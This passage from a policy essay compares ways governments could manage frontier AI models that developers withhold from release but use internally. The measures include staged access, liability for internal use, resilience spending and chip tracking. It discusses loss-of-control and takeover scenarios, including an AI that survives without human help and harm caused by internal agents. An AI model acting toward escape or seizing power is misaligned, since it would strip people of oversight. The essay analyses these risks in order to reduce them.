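Security may lose the least from slower deployment, because a few large software makers can fix flaws for billions of users. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay still argues that Glasswing is insufficient on its own, since schools, hospitals and small agencies also need help. Safety research could keep much of the benefit if outside researchers got deep access and could publish what they found. Public understanding would gain very little, because most people would have to take someone else's word for what the model could do.

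The effect of staged access on power depends on who gets access. Barak points out that legislatures and courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive branch. If only security agencies got a new model, staged access could strengthen the officials whom the other branches are supposed to check. Barak suggests using AI to monitor secret government work, since an AI monitor could be allowed to see more than a human inspector if its memory is erased afterwards. Allied governments would need a guarantee that Washington couldn't cut them off within hours, as it did in June. A copy of the model on their own computers would provide that, but would also give thieves another target.

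Every new member adds some risk. If each organisation had a 0.5% chance per year of letting an outsider use the model, the chance of at least one leak would be 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200. (These figures are invented, and a developer can close a misused account, which it can't do with stolen parameters.)

A more basic objection is that somebody has to choose the members. Barak worries about restricting advanced AI to "the blessed few". A developer could use access to reward friendly politicians or punish critics. Published criteria would help, as would a fixed date for each expansion of access, which the developer could postpone only by naming a specific danger.

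### Make developers pay for harm from internal use

*Beware delaying public deployment* warns that ordinary liability would widen the gap, based on the assumption that internal use causes no direct harm. Incidents such as the Medicare breach undermine that assumption.

A law could make developers pay for such harm whether or not the model was on sale, and even if their staff had been careful. The Senate's proposed duty of care might cover some of it, depending on the wording. Trout's proposal for compulsory catastrophe insurance could also cover internal use. Neither state law gives victims a new right to sue, because only the attorney general can seek the fines. Victims may still have claims under ordinary negligence law.

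Liability also depends on victims finding out who harmed them. Suppose a developer's internal agents do $100 million of damage to outsiders each year, but victims trace only a tenth of it. The developer pays $10 million and has too little reason to prevent the rest. A court could correct this by multiplying the damages owed by ten, the inverse of the share traced. Mandatory incident reports would help victims trace more of the damage, so liability works better alongside reporting duties.

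Liability would probably reduce ordinary accidents, though developers would pay higher insurance premiums and might do some useful research more slowly. It would do much less to prevent the worst cases, because no court could collect damages after an AI or a small group had seized power.

### Spend on resilience and public services

Governments could also make release safer by paying for defences against cyberattacks and pandemics and teaching public agencies to use AI well. Barak notes that many hospitals and city halls can't afford full-time security staff, and expects AI agents to do much of that work cheaply. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) summarises proposals from the Institute for Progress that include investing in resilience and keeping international cooperation possible.

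Narayanan and Kapoor explain in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute why governments have done so little to build resilience. Legislators have to fund it and many agencies have to cooperate, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order. Restrictions also feel fair because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor want a higher bar for "extraordinary" interventions. These act on harms that haven't happened yet, burden people who aren't directly responsible for them, and bypass normal lawmaking. The June order against Fable 5 arguably did all three. Spending on resilience does none of them, but it takes years and public money, and it has little effect on a dangerous model that is still inside a company.

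Public-sector adoption also makes AI harder to switch off, unless agencies use more than one supplier and keep enough staff to work without it. These precautions would reduce the savings that make AI attractive to them.

### How governments could lose the choice

Governments may have to act before they know which measures they need. Barnett lists 15 developments that could stop them from restraining AI later, even if they all wanted to. Countries would enforce Barnett's limit on large training runs by keeping large groups of chips in monitored data centres, restricting research that would make the limit useless, and checking on one another.

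Barnett considers five of the 15 almost impossible to reverse:

- better algorithms that make training cheaper
- a new, much more efficient kind of AI
- building a catastrophically dangerous model
- releasing such a model
- releasing an AI that can survive without human help

Withholding release prevents only the last two, and only if nobody steals the model. If deployment stalls but research continues, the window for restraint can therefore close while the public sees nothing. Slow adoption helps keep that window open a little longer, because restraint is politically harder in a society that depends on AI.

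Nobody knows where the point of no return is, so Barnett recommends acting early. Governments could require new chips to report their location, keep the number of chip factories small, make developers report capabilities, and place inspectors inside AI companies. Barnett admits that major powers are unlikely to accept intrusive checks today. But the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

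This plan would also concentrate power. Barnett suggests steering small buyers towards rented computing in large data centres, where chips are easier to track. That would leave more of the world's AI hardware with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A government able to stop any training run could also use that power against companies it disliked. The case for acting now is therefore stronger for measures that give governments information than for measures that control who may own chips.

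### Comparing the measures

Reporting duties and resilience measures are the easiest to start with, because they take nobody's access away and remain useful if AI progress slows. They are not enough to prevent loss of control if research continues at full speed. Preventing that would require limits on training and internal use that rivals also accept. The table compares each measure with a scenario in which a developer withholds its best model but keeps using it internally at full speed. The ratings are rough judgements.

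| Measure | Misuse | Loss of control | Power concentration | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow training and internal use along with release | Lower | Much lower if rivals slow too | Lower | Rivals may not slow |
| Release models before using them for AI research | Higher if dangerous models come out | Probably lower | Lower | It helps attackers and rivals |
| Duties on internal use | Slightly lower through better security | Somewhat lower | Lower if several bodies see the reports | Reports alone stop nothing |
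| Access in stages | Lower if defenders act faster than leaks occur | Somewhat lower | Lower if courts, legislators and allies get access | Somebody chooses who gets in |
| Liability for internal use | Little change | Lower for ordinary accidents | Little change | Nobody can collect after a takeover |
| Resilience and public-sector adoption | Lower after some years | Little change, or higher if people become dependent | Lower if agencies keep several suppliers | It is slow and needs public money |
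| Tracking chips and preparing limits | Lower if governments use the limits | Lower if governments use the limits | Could go either way | It gives governments and cloud companies more power |
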